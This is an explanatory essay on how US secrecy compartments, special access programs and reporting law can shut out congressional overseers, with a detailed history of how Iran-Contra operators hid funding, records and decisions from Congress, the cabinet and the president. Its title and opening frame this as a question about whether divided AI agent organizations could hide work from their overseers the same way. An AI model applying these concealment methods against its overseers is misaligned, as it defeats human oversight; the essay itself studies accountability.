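# How secrecy compartments hide programs from political overseers, and whether divided AI agent organizations could do the same

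## What is a secrecy compartment, and who is entitled to see inside it?

A secrecy compartment is a body of secret information open only to people named on its own access list. Even an officer with the highest general clearance has no right to see the information without being on that list. Governments create compartments for the secrets they most want to protect, such as new weapons or the identities of spies.

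Compartments are meant to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services. But the people inside them also answer to others. A program manager answers to a cabinet secretary, the secretary to a president and a legislature, and those two to voters. A principal is the person or body on whose authority others act, and an overseer is anyone charged with checking the work on a principal's behalf, such as a congressional committee or an auditor. Restrictions that keep out spies can also keep out overseers. The same problem may arise with AI agents (language models run in a loop with tools), because developers who assign many agents to one task often give each agent only the information it needs for its part. The American rules on secret programs are a good starting point because the government publishes them in detail.

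### Clearances, need to know and access lists

The United States sorts secrets into three levels by the harm that disclosure could do. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be "serious", and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described this system in its chapter *Rethinking Classification*. At that time, 71 percent of classified information was Secret and 9 percent was Top Secret.

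A clearance permits its holder to handle information up to a given level, but doesn't by itself give access to any of it. Under the need-to-know rule, the holder must also have a work reason that whoever controls the information accepts. The commission found that people had argued for decades over how well agencies followed this rule, and that computer networks were making it harder to follow. Intelink, the intelligence agencies' version of the internet, let cleared staff reach material they might not really need.

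Agencies responded by adding more restrictions. Thirteen categories known as Sigmas restrict access to nuclear weapons data, and the marking ORCON forbids anyone to pass a document on without its originator's approval. Compartments go further by limiting access to people named on a roster. Intelligence agencies call the information they protect this way Sensitive Compartmented Information. The Pentagon has special access programs, which limit access more strictly than their classification level alone would require.

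The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets the rules for getting onto a Pentagon program's access list. Someone already inside the program must nominate the candidate and vouch for their need to know and likely contribution. An official with authority over access then decides. Candidates need a current Secret or Top Secret clearance and an acceptable investigation or continuous vetting. They must also accept that they may be given a random polygraph test, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The department's companion *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits each list to the minimum number of people necessary, but allows access on the grounds of a contribution to oversight as well as to the work itself.

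The Deputy Secretary of Defense or the director of the department's Special Access Program Central Office approves access for anyone in the three branches of government outside the Pentagon, including legislators and White House staff. Members of the defense committees have a standing entitlement to the ordinary programs in their committee's jurisdiction, so approval should be close to a formality for them, but the department still keeps the list of which overseers have access.

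### Why divide secrets at all

The Pentagon may use special access protection only where a statute requires it, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal protections for its classification level are not enough. Keeping the access list short makes a leak less likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying or losing it in a given year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people on the list, the chance that the secret survives the year is 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 37 percent for a thousand people and 95 percent for fifty. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the risk still rises as more people are added. Dividing the information into compartments also limits the loss from any single betrayal, because a spy in one of twenty equal compartments can hand over only a twentieth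 of the whole. If a secret does leak, a short list leaves investigators with few suspects.

Compartments keep information from people who could use it. The commission gave the example of imagery from electro-optical systems, which the government had long held in a highly restricted compartment. Starting in 1995, the government issued about 95 percent of this imagery at the Secret level, which allowed military users, few of whom held a higher clearance, to work with it.

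In the formula, every person on the list adds the same amount to *n*, whatever their role. A senator or an auditor counts as one more possible leak, just as an extra engineer does. A security officer who thinks only about leaks will therefore want fewer overseers, even without wanting to hide anything from them in particular.

### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The government admits that an acknowledged special access program exists but keeps details such as its technologies and techniques secret. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself secret, and nobody may confirm it to an unauthorized person. Officials and journalists often call these "black" programs. One was the bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, designed to house all of Congress in a national emergency. The commission's chapter lists it as a special access program that ran for more than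 thirty years, until the government declassified its existence in 1994.

The difference between the two types matters a great deal to an overseer, who can ask to see a program, argue about a refusal and complain to a superior only after learning that the program exists. Since nomination has to come from inside, an overseer who has never heard of a program must wait for an insider to act first.

A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from normal reporting, so only a few senior committee members are told of it. The Pentagon's senior committee on special access programs reviews each waiver every year.

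Even counting the programs is hard. In 1997 the commission reported roughly 150 approved Pentagon programs, down from 200 in the late 1980s, and about 300 intelligence compartments, down from an estimated 800. Those totals left out the many sub-compartments, which the commission called "SAPs within SAPs". One agency could also fund a program that another managed, which made the programs hard to count and their cost hard to establish.

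### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The main rule is section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which Congress enacted in December 1987. As written, it requires an annual report to the defense committees by March 1. The report gives the total budget request for special access programs. For each program, it also gives a brief description, the major milestones, the actual cost in every past year, and estimates of the total cost and of the cost in the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. A separate report on new programs, due by February 1, must justify their special status, estimate their cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. That last item lets a committee catch duplication that people inside the programs might never notice, because the programs are walled off from one another.

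Certain events require further notice to the committees. The Secretary of Defense must report a planned change of classification or a planned declassification at least 14 days ahead, except in unusual circumstances. The Secretary must also promptly notify the committees when the department changes its criteria for special access status. A new program may not start until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it.

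The evidence indicates that the legal duty to submit the annual report ended on December 31, 2021, although section 119 still included the March 1 deadline in a copy of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* from August 2026. An editorial note under the official text gives the 2021 end date for the reports in subsections (a) and (b), which are the annual report and the report on new programs, and cites section 1061 of a 2016 defense act. The U.S. Code's *Executive department* (2018) reprints that section, in which Congress spared a list of reports, including these two, from an earlier mass termination. The section then set the end of 2021 as the final date for every report on the list except four, and neither special access report is among those four. The editorial note was still in the official text that the Government Publishing Office issued in August 2025. A later act could in principle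 have restored the duty without the code's editors recording it.

Section 119 now requires less than its text suggests. The notice before a new program, the 30-day wait and the reports on classification changes all survive, but the law doesn't prescribe what the notice must contain. A committee that receives one has no right under section 119 to the cost estimate, the justification or the list of similar programs that used to come in February.

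The department's own rules fill part of the gap. The 2024 policy makes the Central Office responsible for guiding annual reviews and reports in line with "congressional review and reporting requirements", but doesn't name those requirements. The Department of Defense instruction also provides for sending budget justification materials to the defense and intelligence committees, and for notice when the information under special access protection changes. So Congress very probably still receives regular information about these programs, but much of it comes through the committees' control of money and under department rules that the department can rewrite.

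The published rules also leave unclear whether the Pentagon reads the 30-day wait as applying to every new program. The department organizes its programs in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top and compartments and sub-compartments beneath them. Its instruction repeats the wait only for new umbrellas, but the department expects those to be rare and most new secrets to go into existing programs. The same instruction treats each program at every tier as a special access program, and section 119 makes no exception for the lower tiers. The statute prevails over the instruction, so a new sub-compartment ought to wait 30 days too.

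### Who is told of a waived program

Section 119 lets the Secretary omit information from a report, case by case, after deciding that including it "would adversely affect the national security". The Secretary must then give that information, and the reasons for the waiver, to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The House and the Senate each have an Armed Services Committee and an Appropriations Committee, which makes eight of Congress's 535 voting members. Section 119 also names the defense subcommittee of each Appropriations Committee, and counting those separately gives twelve posts, though one legislator may hold two of them.

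Read literally, the waiver is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only the contents of the annual report, the new-program report and the classification-change report. The statute still requires notice to the committees, not just their leaders, and a 30-day wait. The first two reports ended in 2021, so the waiver now applies only to the classification-change report.

The category remains mainly as a rule about access. Under the 2024 instruction, only the chair, the ranking member, the staff directors and one security manager of each defense or intelligence committee may enter a waived program under that committee's jurisdiction, and only the staff directors receive budget justifications. Any other member needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the deputy. When the commission wrote in 1997, the leaders received only oral briefings on such programs, so they had no document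 to study or show a lawyer.

Restrictions on staff access also limit oversight of the non-waived programs. Each defense and intelligence committee may have one professional staff member per party with access to all such programs in its jurisdiction. Members' personal staff get no access. The intelligence committees may see only the Pentagon programs that the Secretary or deputy has designated as intelligence-related, so the department's labeling partly determines who has access.

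### Programs outside the main rule

Section 119a of the U.S. Code, *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, covers classified Pentagon work that has extra access controls but lacks special access status, under a lighter scheme than the one for special access programs. It requires an annual report with the same contents as section 119's. The list of reports that expired in 2021 includes section 119's but not section 119a's. Read literally, the code therefore requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on its less restricted programs but not on its more restricted ones. In 2021 Congress also added a clause forbidding the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to limit the defense committees' access to classified programs in their jurisdiction, including special access programs. The text does not settle how that clause fits with a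 waiver, which shuts out most members of the same committees.

Section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*) applies to civilian departments, but not to the intelligence agencies or the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has its own reporting section. A department head can invoke a waiver here too. The waiver changes the form of the report, but the information still goes to the full set of oversight committees.

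In 2022 Congress closed a gap with section 3348a of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. It covers any sensitive program in the parts of the government that the other sections don't reach, including one "established at the direction of the President". The commission had described such programs in 1997 as "national programs" run from the Executive Office of the President, for example to keep the government functioning in a catastrophe. Section 3348a has no waiver clause, and it forbids any spending before a briefing. But only four people are briefed: the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House.

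Separate rules govern covert action, which is activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its own role. Under section 3093 of Title 50, the president must authorize each operation in a finding, a written determination that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow the decision by up to 48 hours, but no finding can authorize something that has already happened. The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four House and Senate leaders and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. If the president doesn't notify even this group beforehand, the president must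 inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

| Kind of program | Usual readers in Congress | Narrowest circle | Wait before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access program (section 119) | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | 8 leaders, or 12 posts with subcommittees | 30 days |
| Pentagon program under alternative controls (119a) | The same four committees | 8 leaders | 30 days; in an emergency, notice within 10 days after the start |
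| Civilian departments (3348) | Committees with jurisdiction, two general oversight committees, chamber leaders | No narrowing | 30 days |
| Programs no other section covers (3348a) | 4 chamber leaders | The same 4 | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing |
| Covert action (3093) | The two intelligence committees | Gang of Eight | No fixed period |

### Secrecy against outsiders and secrecy against the principal

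All these rules can serve two purposes. Secrecy against outsiders keeps information from people with no claim to it, above all foreign governments, while secrecy against the principal keeps it from the people in whose name the work is done. Voters are the ultimate principal, but nobody can tell them a military secret without also telling the adversary, so they rely on representatives to look on their behalf. If the representatives cannot look either, nobody outside the program is checking it for the public.

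Congress wrote the waiver into law and so agreed in advance that most of its members would not hear of certain programs. Excluding a legislator is therefore not necessarily secrecy against the principal. A few people are still told and can object, although it is less clear what they can do alone with the knowledge. Officials do act in secret against the principal when they tell none of the people the law names, as in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when they kept arms sales to Iran from the intelligence committees.

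One way to tell whether secrecy is aimed at outsiders or at the principal is to ask whether the insiders would admit an overseer who was certain never to leak. If they would, they are guarding against outsiders, and if they would not, they are guarding against the principal. Nobody can run this test from outside, because the roster looks the same in both cases. The Department of Defense policy contains a similarly ambiguous rule that no contractor may give special access material to a member of Congress without the Central Office's approval. The rule protects secrets from careless handling and gives the department a record of what Congress has received. It also means that a contractor's employee who sees something wrong needs the department's permission before showing the material to a legislator.

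Sometimes the principal prefers not to know. Deniability is an arrangement that lets a superior say, truthfully or plausibly, that he did not know, and a written finding makes this harder by recording the president's authorization. Ignorance at the top can also result from the way an organization divides work and passes reports, without anyone intending to conceal anything. Sociologists call this structural secrecy. An overseer may then hold every clearance and be on every access list, and still not learn what the parts add up to.

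## How did the Iran-Contra operators hide their work from Congress, the cabinet and the president?

In the Iran-Contra affair, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House advisory body, ran two covert operations between 1984 and 1986. They armed rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off the rebels' military funding. They also sold missiles to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon, and spent part of the profit on the rebels. The operators decided for themselves who could know about the operations, without the official roster of a special access program. They left out both congressional intelligence committees, several cabinet members and, on at least one matter, probably the president.

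Two inquiries reconstructed the affair in 1987. President Ronald Reagan appointed the Tower Commission (1987), a three-month review board that could question only those who agreed to talk. Six people refused, and Reagan declined to order the two most important, both military officers, to appear. Select committees of the House and Senate then investigated with subpoena power. Their findings are in the U.S. Congress' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) and its book-length *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988).

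### The two operations

The contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. From December 1981 the CIA supported them under presidential findings and with money from Congress. Congress withdrew its support in stages. In 1982 it barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the Sandinistas, and in 1983 it capped the year's aid at $24 million. Most of the remaining goodwill disappeared in April 1984, when the public learned that the CIA had been involved in mining Nicaragua's harbors. On October 12, 1984, Reagan signed the strictest version of the Boland Amendment. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity involved in intelligence activities" from spending their funds to directly or indirectly support military operations in Nicaragua.

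Reagan still wanted the contras kept together "body and soul", as his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, put it. McFarlane gave the job to a Marine on his staff, Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North. North reported to McFarlane and then to McFarlane's deputy, Admiral John Poindexter, who succeeded him in December 1985. North and Poindexter testified that they thought the amendment did not apply to the NSC staff, but McFarlane testified that it did.

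The Iranian operation began in the summer of 1985. The United States had embargoed arms to Iran since 1979 and was urging other governments to do the same. Reagan nevertheless allowed Israel to sell Iran American-made missiles, which the United States would replace. Israel shipped 504 antitank missiles in August and September and 18 antiaircraft missiles in November. From February 1986 the United States sold missiles directly, through private middlemen working with North. Iran eventually received 2,004 antitank missiles and more than 200 spare parts for antiaircraft batteries. Kidnappers released three hostages but seized three more Americans.

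### Money that Congress had not approved

A president normally needs Congress to fund an operation, so refusing funds should stop even an operation that legislators cannot see. North and his superiors got around this by finding money that had never been in the Treasury.

In the spring of 1984, McFarlane told the Saudi ambassador that the administration would almost certainly fail to win more contra aid from Congress. The ambassador offered $1 million a month. McFarlane later insisted that he had not solicited the money. He told Reagan about it by slipping a note card into the president's morning briefing book, so that others at the briefing wouldn't notice, and got the card back with word that Reagan was pleased. In February 1985 the Saudis promised another $24 million, and McFarlane used a note card again.

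| Source of money | When | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, first pledge | From mid-1984 | $8 million | Accounts of the contra leader Adolfo Calero |
| Saudi Arabia, second pledge | February and March 1985 | $24 million | Calero's accounts |
| Taiwan | Late 1985 and early 1986 | $2 million | Swiss account of Lake Resources |
| Private American donors | 1985 and 1986 | $2.7 million | Swiss accounts or Calero's account |
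| Surplus from arms for Iran | From November 1985 | $800,000, then more than $6 million and more than $8 million | Swiss accounts; only part was spent on the contras |
| Brunei | After August 1986 | $10 million | The wrong account |

The first three rows add up to the $34 million that the committees traced to other countries. The committees still called Saudi Arabia "Country 2" in their published report.

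On June 25, 1984, Reagan, Vice President George Bush and senior cabinet members met to discuss whether other countries could fund the contras. Secretary of State George Shultz passed on a warning from the White House chief of staff that acting as a conduit for such money would be an "impeachable offense". McFarlane advised everyone to do nothing until the Justice Department gave an opinion. He had already secured the Saudi money but didn't mention it. North arranged the transfer to Calero the same day.

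In July 1985 North took control of the money from the contras and had donors pay into a Geneva account in the name of a company called Lake Resources. The arms sales to Iran brought in more money. In November 1985 Israel advanced $1 million to transport 120 antiaircraft missiles. Only 18 were shipped, and North had more than $800,000 of the leftover money set aside for the contras. He set prices for the 1986 sales to produce a surplus, with a markup of more than 200 percent. The use of money from the Iran sales for the contras became known as the diversion. Because the missiles had been government property, the committees' majority held that the profit belonged to taxpayers.

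The hidden money distorted discussion inside the government. On May 16, 1986, Reagan and his advisers met because the contras were running short of money. Congress had by then allowed the State Department to ask other countries for humanitarian aid, and Shultz proposed doing so. Nobody mentioned that Saudi Arabia had already given $32 million and Taiwan $2 million. Later that day, North wrote to Poindexter that more than $6 million was available, which Poindexter knew came from the arms sales. Poindexter testified that he did not tell Reagan. The search for foreign donors went ahead, and in August an assistant secretary of state, Elliott Abrams, traveled to London under an alias to ask Brunei for $10 million. Brunei paid, but the money never reached the intended account because North or his secretary had transposed digits in the account number.

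North also wanted Congress to think the contras were poorer than they were, because he was lobbying for renewed aid. He told Calero that the new financing must stay secret and that "the Congress must believe that there continues to be an urgent need for funding".

### A private organization to do the government's work

Besides money, North needed a way to deliver weapons, and Congress had barred the CIA and the Pentagon from helping. He turned to Richard Secord, a retired Air Force major general, and Secord's business partner Albert Hakim. They called their network of companies the Enterprise.

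North, Secord and the contra leaders met in Miami in July 1985 and agreed to airdrop supplies to fighters inside Nicaragua. The Enterprise bought five planes, hired crews, stocked a warehouse in El Salvador and built an airstrip at Santa Elena in Costa Rica. It also had a ship, the *Erria*, and its own secure communications. By April 1986 it was flying supplies to the northern contras almost every day. In September 1986 it delivered more than 180,000 pounds of military supplies to the southern front. When North tried to persuade the CIA to buy the whole operation, he valued its assets at more than $4.5 million.

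The companies were registered abroad, which made it easy for officials to deny a government role. After Costa Rica revealed the airstrip in September 1986, North reported to Poindexter that the Panamanian company that owned it would cease to exist by noon, that its $48,000 had moved to another account, and that its office and files were gone. The man named as the buyer of the land did not exist. North wrote that the operation had no "USG [U.S. government] fingerprints".

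But government officials directed and supported the Enterprise throughout. North set its priorities and approved details as small as an extension to the warehouse. Lewis Tambs, the U.S. ambassador to Costa Rica, and Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief there, helped set up the airstrip, and Fernandez passed on the locations of troops waiting for supplies. Robert Owen, North's courier, also held a contract from the State Department's humanitarian aid office, which barred him from any work on lethal supplies. After his trips to Central America, he wrote one report on weapons for North and another on humanitarian work for that office, in which an official would have found nothing wrong.

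North testified that CIA Director William Casey had wanted a permanent version of this, a covert capability that could be taken "off the shelf" and financed without Congress. Casey died in May 1987 without testifying, and two of his senior colleagues said he would not have approved. The committees believed he was involved, but acknowledged that nearly all the evidence came from North, who used it in his own defense.

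Private ownership also hid the operation's finances from the men in charge. Secord put his average markup on contra weapons at about 20 percent, but the committees calculated 38 percent. Calero thought he was buying them at cost. Most of the profit from the Iran arms sales stayed in the Enterprise's accounts. North and Poindexter, who had avoided the government's auditors and had no reliable substitute, both testified that they had not known this.

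### Keeping records out of reach

The NSC numbered and filed most of its memoranda, so a later search could find them, but North wrote some without logging them. In 1986 he moved much of his correspondence to PROF, the White House's internal electronic mail, because he mistakenly believed it was more secure. Poindexter set up a channel called "Private Blank Check" so that North's messages would reach him without passing through the usual NSC staff.

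North obtained encryption devices called KL-43s from the National Security Agency for people outside the White House, although the law forbade intelligence agencies to support the operation. On January 15, 1986, he gave the devices to Secord and Fernandez, as well as to the president of the airline that maintained the planes and a few others. The recipients got new keys every month.

These habits limited what the NSC found when Congress asked for documents. In August 1985, after press reports about North, Representative Michael Barnes requested the NSC's records on his dealings with the contras. An NSC information officer searched only the official files and found about 50 relevant documents. McFarlane picked out six that he thought raised real questions about compliance with the law, including one that proposed seizing or sinking a ship carrying arms to Nicaragua. The search missed an unlogged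 memorandum from November 1984 in which North described passing intelligence on Sandinista helicopters to Calero.

McFarlane and North then discussed changing the six documents. McFarlane said North had offered to clear up ambiguities, but North said McFarlane had told him to "fix" the documents. In one altered draft, a recommendation to ask existing donors for $15 to $20 million became a recommendation to persuade Congress. McFarlane wrote to Congress that nobody on the NSC staff had violated the letter or spirit of the law. When Barnes came to the White House, McFarlane pointed to a stack of papers and offered to let him read them there, knowing that a busy congressman would probably refuse. Barnes refused and asked McFarlane to send them to the House Intelligence Committee instead, and the correspondence ended there. The committee's chairman, Lee Hamilton, questioned McFarlane in person,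 accepted his word and dropped the inquiry.

The executive branch's own overseer, the Intelligence Oversight Board, also failed to uncover the operation, although it had access to the most sensitive programs. The board sent its counsel, Bretton Sciaroni, to investigate. The NSC's lawyer gave him an inch-thick pile of documents that did not include the six, and told him that it was the relevant material. North spoke to him for five minutes and denied everything. The board concluded that North had given the contras no military or fundraising help. North later testified that Sciaroni had "absolutely no need to know the details", applying the ordinary need-to-know rule to exclude a man whose job was to check whether the operation was legal.

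A finding is supposed to make the president who signs it responsible for what it approves. Reagan never signed one for North's contra operation. On December 5, 1985, he signed one retroactively approving the November missile shipment to Iran. It described a plain exchange of arms for hostages and did not mention better relations with Iran, which the administration later said was the main purpose. Reagan's subordinate Poindexter destroyed the finding on November 21, 1986, and testified that he did so because its disclosure would have embarrassed the president politically.

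### Who was kept from knowing what

The operators hid different things from different people. Shultz had objected to foreign funding in 1984, so McFarlane did not tell him about the Saudi money. Reagan didn't tell him either, even when he briefed Shultz on the February 1985 meeting at which the Saudi leader had promised the second donation. Shultz learned about the money in June 1986, when McFarlane telephoned him after leaving government. In May 1986 Poindexter told Shultz that the Iran initiative was over, just as McFarlane was leaving for Tehran with missile parts.

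Poindexter kept the details of the contra operation from Donald Regan, who was now White House chief of staff, because he thought Regan talked too much to the press and might "make a slip". Casey tried to keep the CIA's career staff away from North's work so nobody could accuse the agency of breaking the law. Yet Fernandez and other field officers helped North, and reports on many of the flights reached CIA headquarters.

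Poindexter tried to hide North's operational work even from Casey. In May 1986 he sent North a message titled "Be Cautious", telling him to discuss the work with nobody else, Casey included, and to spread a cover story that Poindexter had made him stop. Casey was cleared for nearly everything and sympathized with the operation, but congressional committees could call him to testify, and Poindexter gave this as his reason. North said he kept telling Casey everything.

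Officials who did not know about the operation could also be useful as witnesses. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on March 26, 1985, Senator Christopher Dodd asked Assistant Secretary of State Langhorne Motley about rumors that the administration might pay the contras through friendly countries. Motley replied that the Boland Amendment ruled out soliciting or encouraging such help, "and we have refrained from doing that because of the prohibition." The second Saudi donation was arriving that month. The Iran-Contra committees found that the contributions had been concealed from Motley, who was describing his department's policy as he understood it.

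Senators can catch a lying witness through nervousness, contradictions or a conflicting document, but Motley believed what he was saying, and further questions would have produced the same answer. The people who knew about the money could have corrected him but kept quiet. Casey had done the same in May 1984, when Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was not approaching other countries for contra aid. Casey was testifying with Dam and knew of such approaches, but did not correct him.

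### Officials who preferred not to know

The operators did not have to hide much from Abrams, who succeeded Motley and worked with North regularly. He later said that he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". After the Sandinistas shot down a supply plane in October 1986, Abrams declared publicly that the flight had no connection to the government. He knew that North was monitoring the private supply network, and he spoke to North at the time, but he did not ask him about the plane. Abrams explained that an admission would have contradicted everything North had told him before. North said of Abrams, "He knew." A CIA official who sat with Abrams on the group coordinating Central American policy testified that the flat denial had surprised him, because he assumed that Abrams had a broad idea of what North was doing. CIA officials said that they too "actively shunned information"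 about who was funding the contras, and discouraged people from telling them.

Poindexter knew far more than Abrams, but he left himself room to deny that he had expected North to lie to Congress. On August 6, 1986, North was due to answer questions from 11 members of the House Intelligence Committee. North's aide Robert Earl said that North tried to reach Poindexter beforehand to find out what he could say. Poindexter was on leave, and Earl did not think this was a coincidence. North told the members that he had neither raised money for the contras nor given them military advice, which he later admitted was a lie. Poindexter read a summary of the meeting and wrote to him, "well done". Poindexter testified that he had expected North to be evasive but not to lie. The committees did not believe him, because the summary showed that North had misled the members.

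Deniability was originally meant to hide a government's role from foreign adversaries. The committees concluded that the Iran-Contra operators used it to escape accountability within the American government. North testified that he and Casey had agreed as early as 1984 on a "fall guy" who would take the blame if the operation became public, and that he had volunteered. He said Casey told him in November 1986 that North might not be senior enough and that Poindexter might have to take the blame. McFarlane denied that any such plan existed, and Poindexter denied being part of one.

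### What Reagan knew

Reagan clearly knew some of it, including the Saudi money, which he learned about from the note cards and from the Saudi leader himself. Poindexter testified that in December 1985 he told Reagan about the Costa Rican airstrip, and that Reagan understood in general terms that North was helping to keep the contras supplied. Poindexter left out what he called "extraneous detail", such as North's part in getting the airstrip built. Reagan told the Tower board that he had not known the NSC staff was assisting the contras, but a few months later he said publicly that private support for them had been "my idea".

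On Iran, the dispute starts with the first approval in August 1985. McFarlane told the Tower Commission that Reagan had telephoned him to authorize the Israeli sale and promised to take "all the heat for that". Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger thought Reagan had agreed to drop the idea. Shultz recalled arguing against the sale, but not any call about a decision. Reagan first said he had approved the sale, and later said he could not remember. Nobody had written the decision down, so an overseer with full access to everyone's files would have found no order to examine.

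The most damaging question was whether Reagan knew about the diversion. Poindexter testified that he had approved it himself and deliberately kept it from Reagan. North said that he had assumed Reagan knew. He had told Secord that he had discussed it with the president, but testified that he made this up to raise Secord's morale. The committees' majority accepted that no evidence contradicted Reagan's denial, but added that the shredding and Casey's death left the record incomplete. In *Minority Report*, eight Republican members, including Cheney and Broomfield, objected that this caveat was an attempt to create doubt without evidence. They pointed out that Reagan's diaries and the testimony of several other officials supported Poindexter's account.

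The minority's argument is stronger on this point, because Reagan's ignorance of the diversion fits both the surviving documents and Poindexter's stated aim of protecting the president. But that doesn't settle whether Reagan was responsible. As the committees' majority argued, he had set the two policies and tolerated an atmosphere in which his staff felt certain that they were doing what he wanted. Reagan also seems to have been misled about a plan Hakim had negotiated with Iranian contacts, which included a promise to help free 17 prisoners convicted of bombings in Kuwait. Poindexter testified that Reagan had approved the plan, but Shultz said that when he told Reagan about the prisoners in December 1986, the president reacted "like he had been kicked in the belly".

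### How the operations came apart

The secrecy first failed in places the NSC staff did not control. In early September 1986 North learned that Costa Rica's new government was about to announce the airstrip. Tambs telephoned President Óscar Arias, and the press conference was called off, but Arias's officials went ahead about three weeks later. On October 5 the Sandinistas shot down one of the Enterprise's planes, which was carrying 10,000 pounds of ammunition. Three of the crew died, and the Sandinistas captured the only survivor, Eugene Hasenfus. Papers in the wreckage linked the plane to Southern Air Transport, an airline the CIA had once owned. Three days after the crash, Reagan told reporters that the plane had "absolutely" no connection to the government. The committees found no evidence that he knew this was false. Poindexter knew, and testified that he had been too busy with a summit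 meeting to correct the record.

The FBI and the Customs Service began to look into the airline. North telephoned both to vouch for it, and the Customs official he spoke to narrowed the investigation. A full investigation could have exposed both the Iran and contra operations, because in May 1986 the airline's crew had flown missile parts to Tehran and picked up weapons for the contras in Europe on the way back. The Enterprise had paid for both jobs with a single wire transfer.

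On November 3 the Lebanese magazine *Al-Shiraa* revealed the American arms sales to Iran and McFarlane's trip to Tehran. Poindexter urged Reagan to say nothing while more hostages might still be released. At a White House meeting on November 10, he told Reagan and the senior cabinet members that Iran had received 1,000 antitank missiles, about half the true number. Reagan repeated the figure at a news conference on November 19 and denied that any other country had taken part.

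Meanwhile North, McFarlane and Poindexter were preparing a false chronology. Its weakest point was the November 1985 shipment of antiaircraft missiles, which a CIA-owned airline had carried to Iran before any finding existed. The cover story was that the Americans had believed the cargo was oil-drilling equipment. Casey was due to testify on November 21, 1986, and North had revised his draft statement to say that nobody in the government had known about the missiles at the time.

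A note at the State Department upset this plan. McFarlane had told Shultz about the shipment in November 1985, and Shultz's assistant, Charles Hill, had written down the conversation, including the word "HAWKS", the name of the missiles. The department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, warned the White House and the Justice Department, and said he would leave the government if Casey gave the statement as drafted. Casey dropped the claim from his prepared text but returned to the cover story when senators questioned him. The operators had tried to control every record of the shipment, but this one was in the files of a department they had mostly excluded.

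Attorney General Edwin Meese told Reagan on November 21 that the administration had no coherent picture of the Iran initiative because it had been so heavily compartmentalized, and Reagan authorized him to gather the facts. Poindexter was in the room, so the operators had warning. That day Poindexter destroyed the December finding, and North had his secretary, Fawn Hall, retype old memos without the references to foreign money and military help. North, Hall and Earl also shredded documents. Earl described the work as an effort to "close down the compartment".

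They missed at least one important memorandum, which described the diversion. One of Meese's assistants found it on November 22, and Meese announced the diversion to the public on November 25. North still protected the Enterprise by telling Meese that the Israelis had sent the money directly to accounts set up by Calero. Meese repeated this in public, although the committees found that it conflicted with information his own inquiry had received. The public did not learn about the Enterprise until the committees' hearings in 1987.

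The PROF channel kept other NSC staff from reading North and Poindexter's correspondence, but it also preserved their messages, often with the date and the writer's own explanation. PROF ran on a mainframe managed by the White House Communications Agency, so the two men could not destroy the evidence by shredding the paper in their own offices. Investigators recovered the messages, including "Be Cautious", and the congressional committees relied on them for much of their account.

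### Why secrecy still limited the prosecutions

Lawrence Walsh, a prosecutor independent of the administration, took over the criminal investigation in December 1986. His Office of Independent Counsel charged 14 people. Juries convicted four, and seven pleaded guilty. Bush, by then president, pardoned two others before their trials. One case collapsed because the administration refused to declassify evidence.

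That last case charged Fernandez, the CIA station chief, with obstruction and false statements. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge decides in advance which secrets a defendant needs for a fair trial. The judge ruled that some classified information was relevant to Fernandez's defense, but Attorney General Richard Thornburgh blocked its disclosure, and Walsh, who had brought the charges, could not release it himself. The judge then dismissed the charges in November 1989, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions*.

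The same problem narrowed the case against North. In March 1988 a grand jury indicted him with Poindexter, Secord and Hakim. The two broadest counts against North covered his dealings with several intelligence agencies and touched on highly classified programs. The Office of Independent Counsel acknowledged in a court filing that these counts caused by far the most difficult problems with classified information. Prosecutors had to drop the central conspiracy charges, and North stood trial on 12 others. The jury convicted him of three, including aiding the obstruction of Congress. An operation that involves more secret programs is harder to try as a whole, and a jury may hear only about the lies told about it afterward.

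North's convictions were thrown out because of his testimony to Congress, not because of classification. Congress had granted him immunity to get that testimony, and the televised hearings had made it widely known. In July 1990 an appeals court ordered a new inquiry into whether it had influenced the trial witnesses, and the judge dismissed the case in September 1991, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993). An appeals court also overturned Poindexter's five convictions. Congress learned the story sooner than it would have from a criminal trial, but as a result neither of the two central operators was left with a conviction. Abrams pleaded guilty to two misdemeanor counts of withholding information from Congress, according to SourceWatch's *Iran Contra*.

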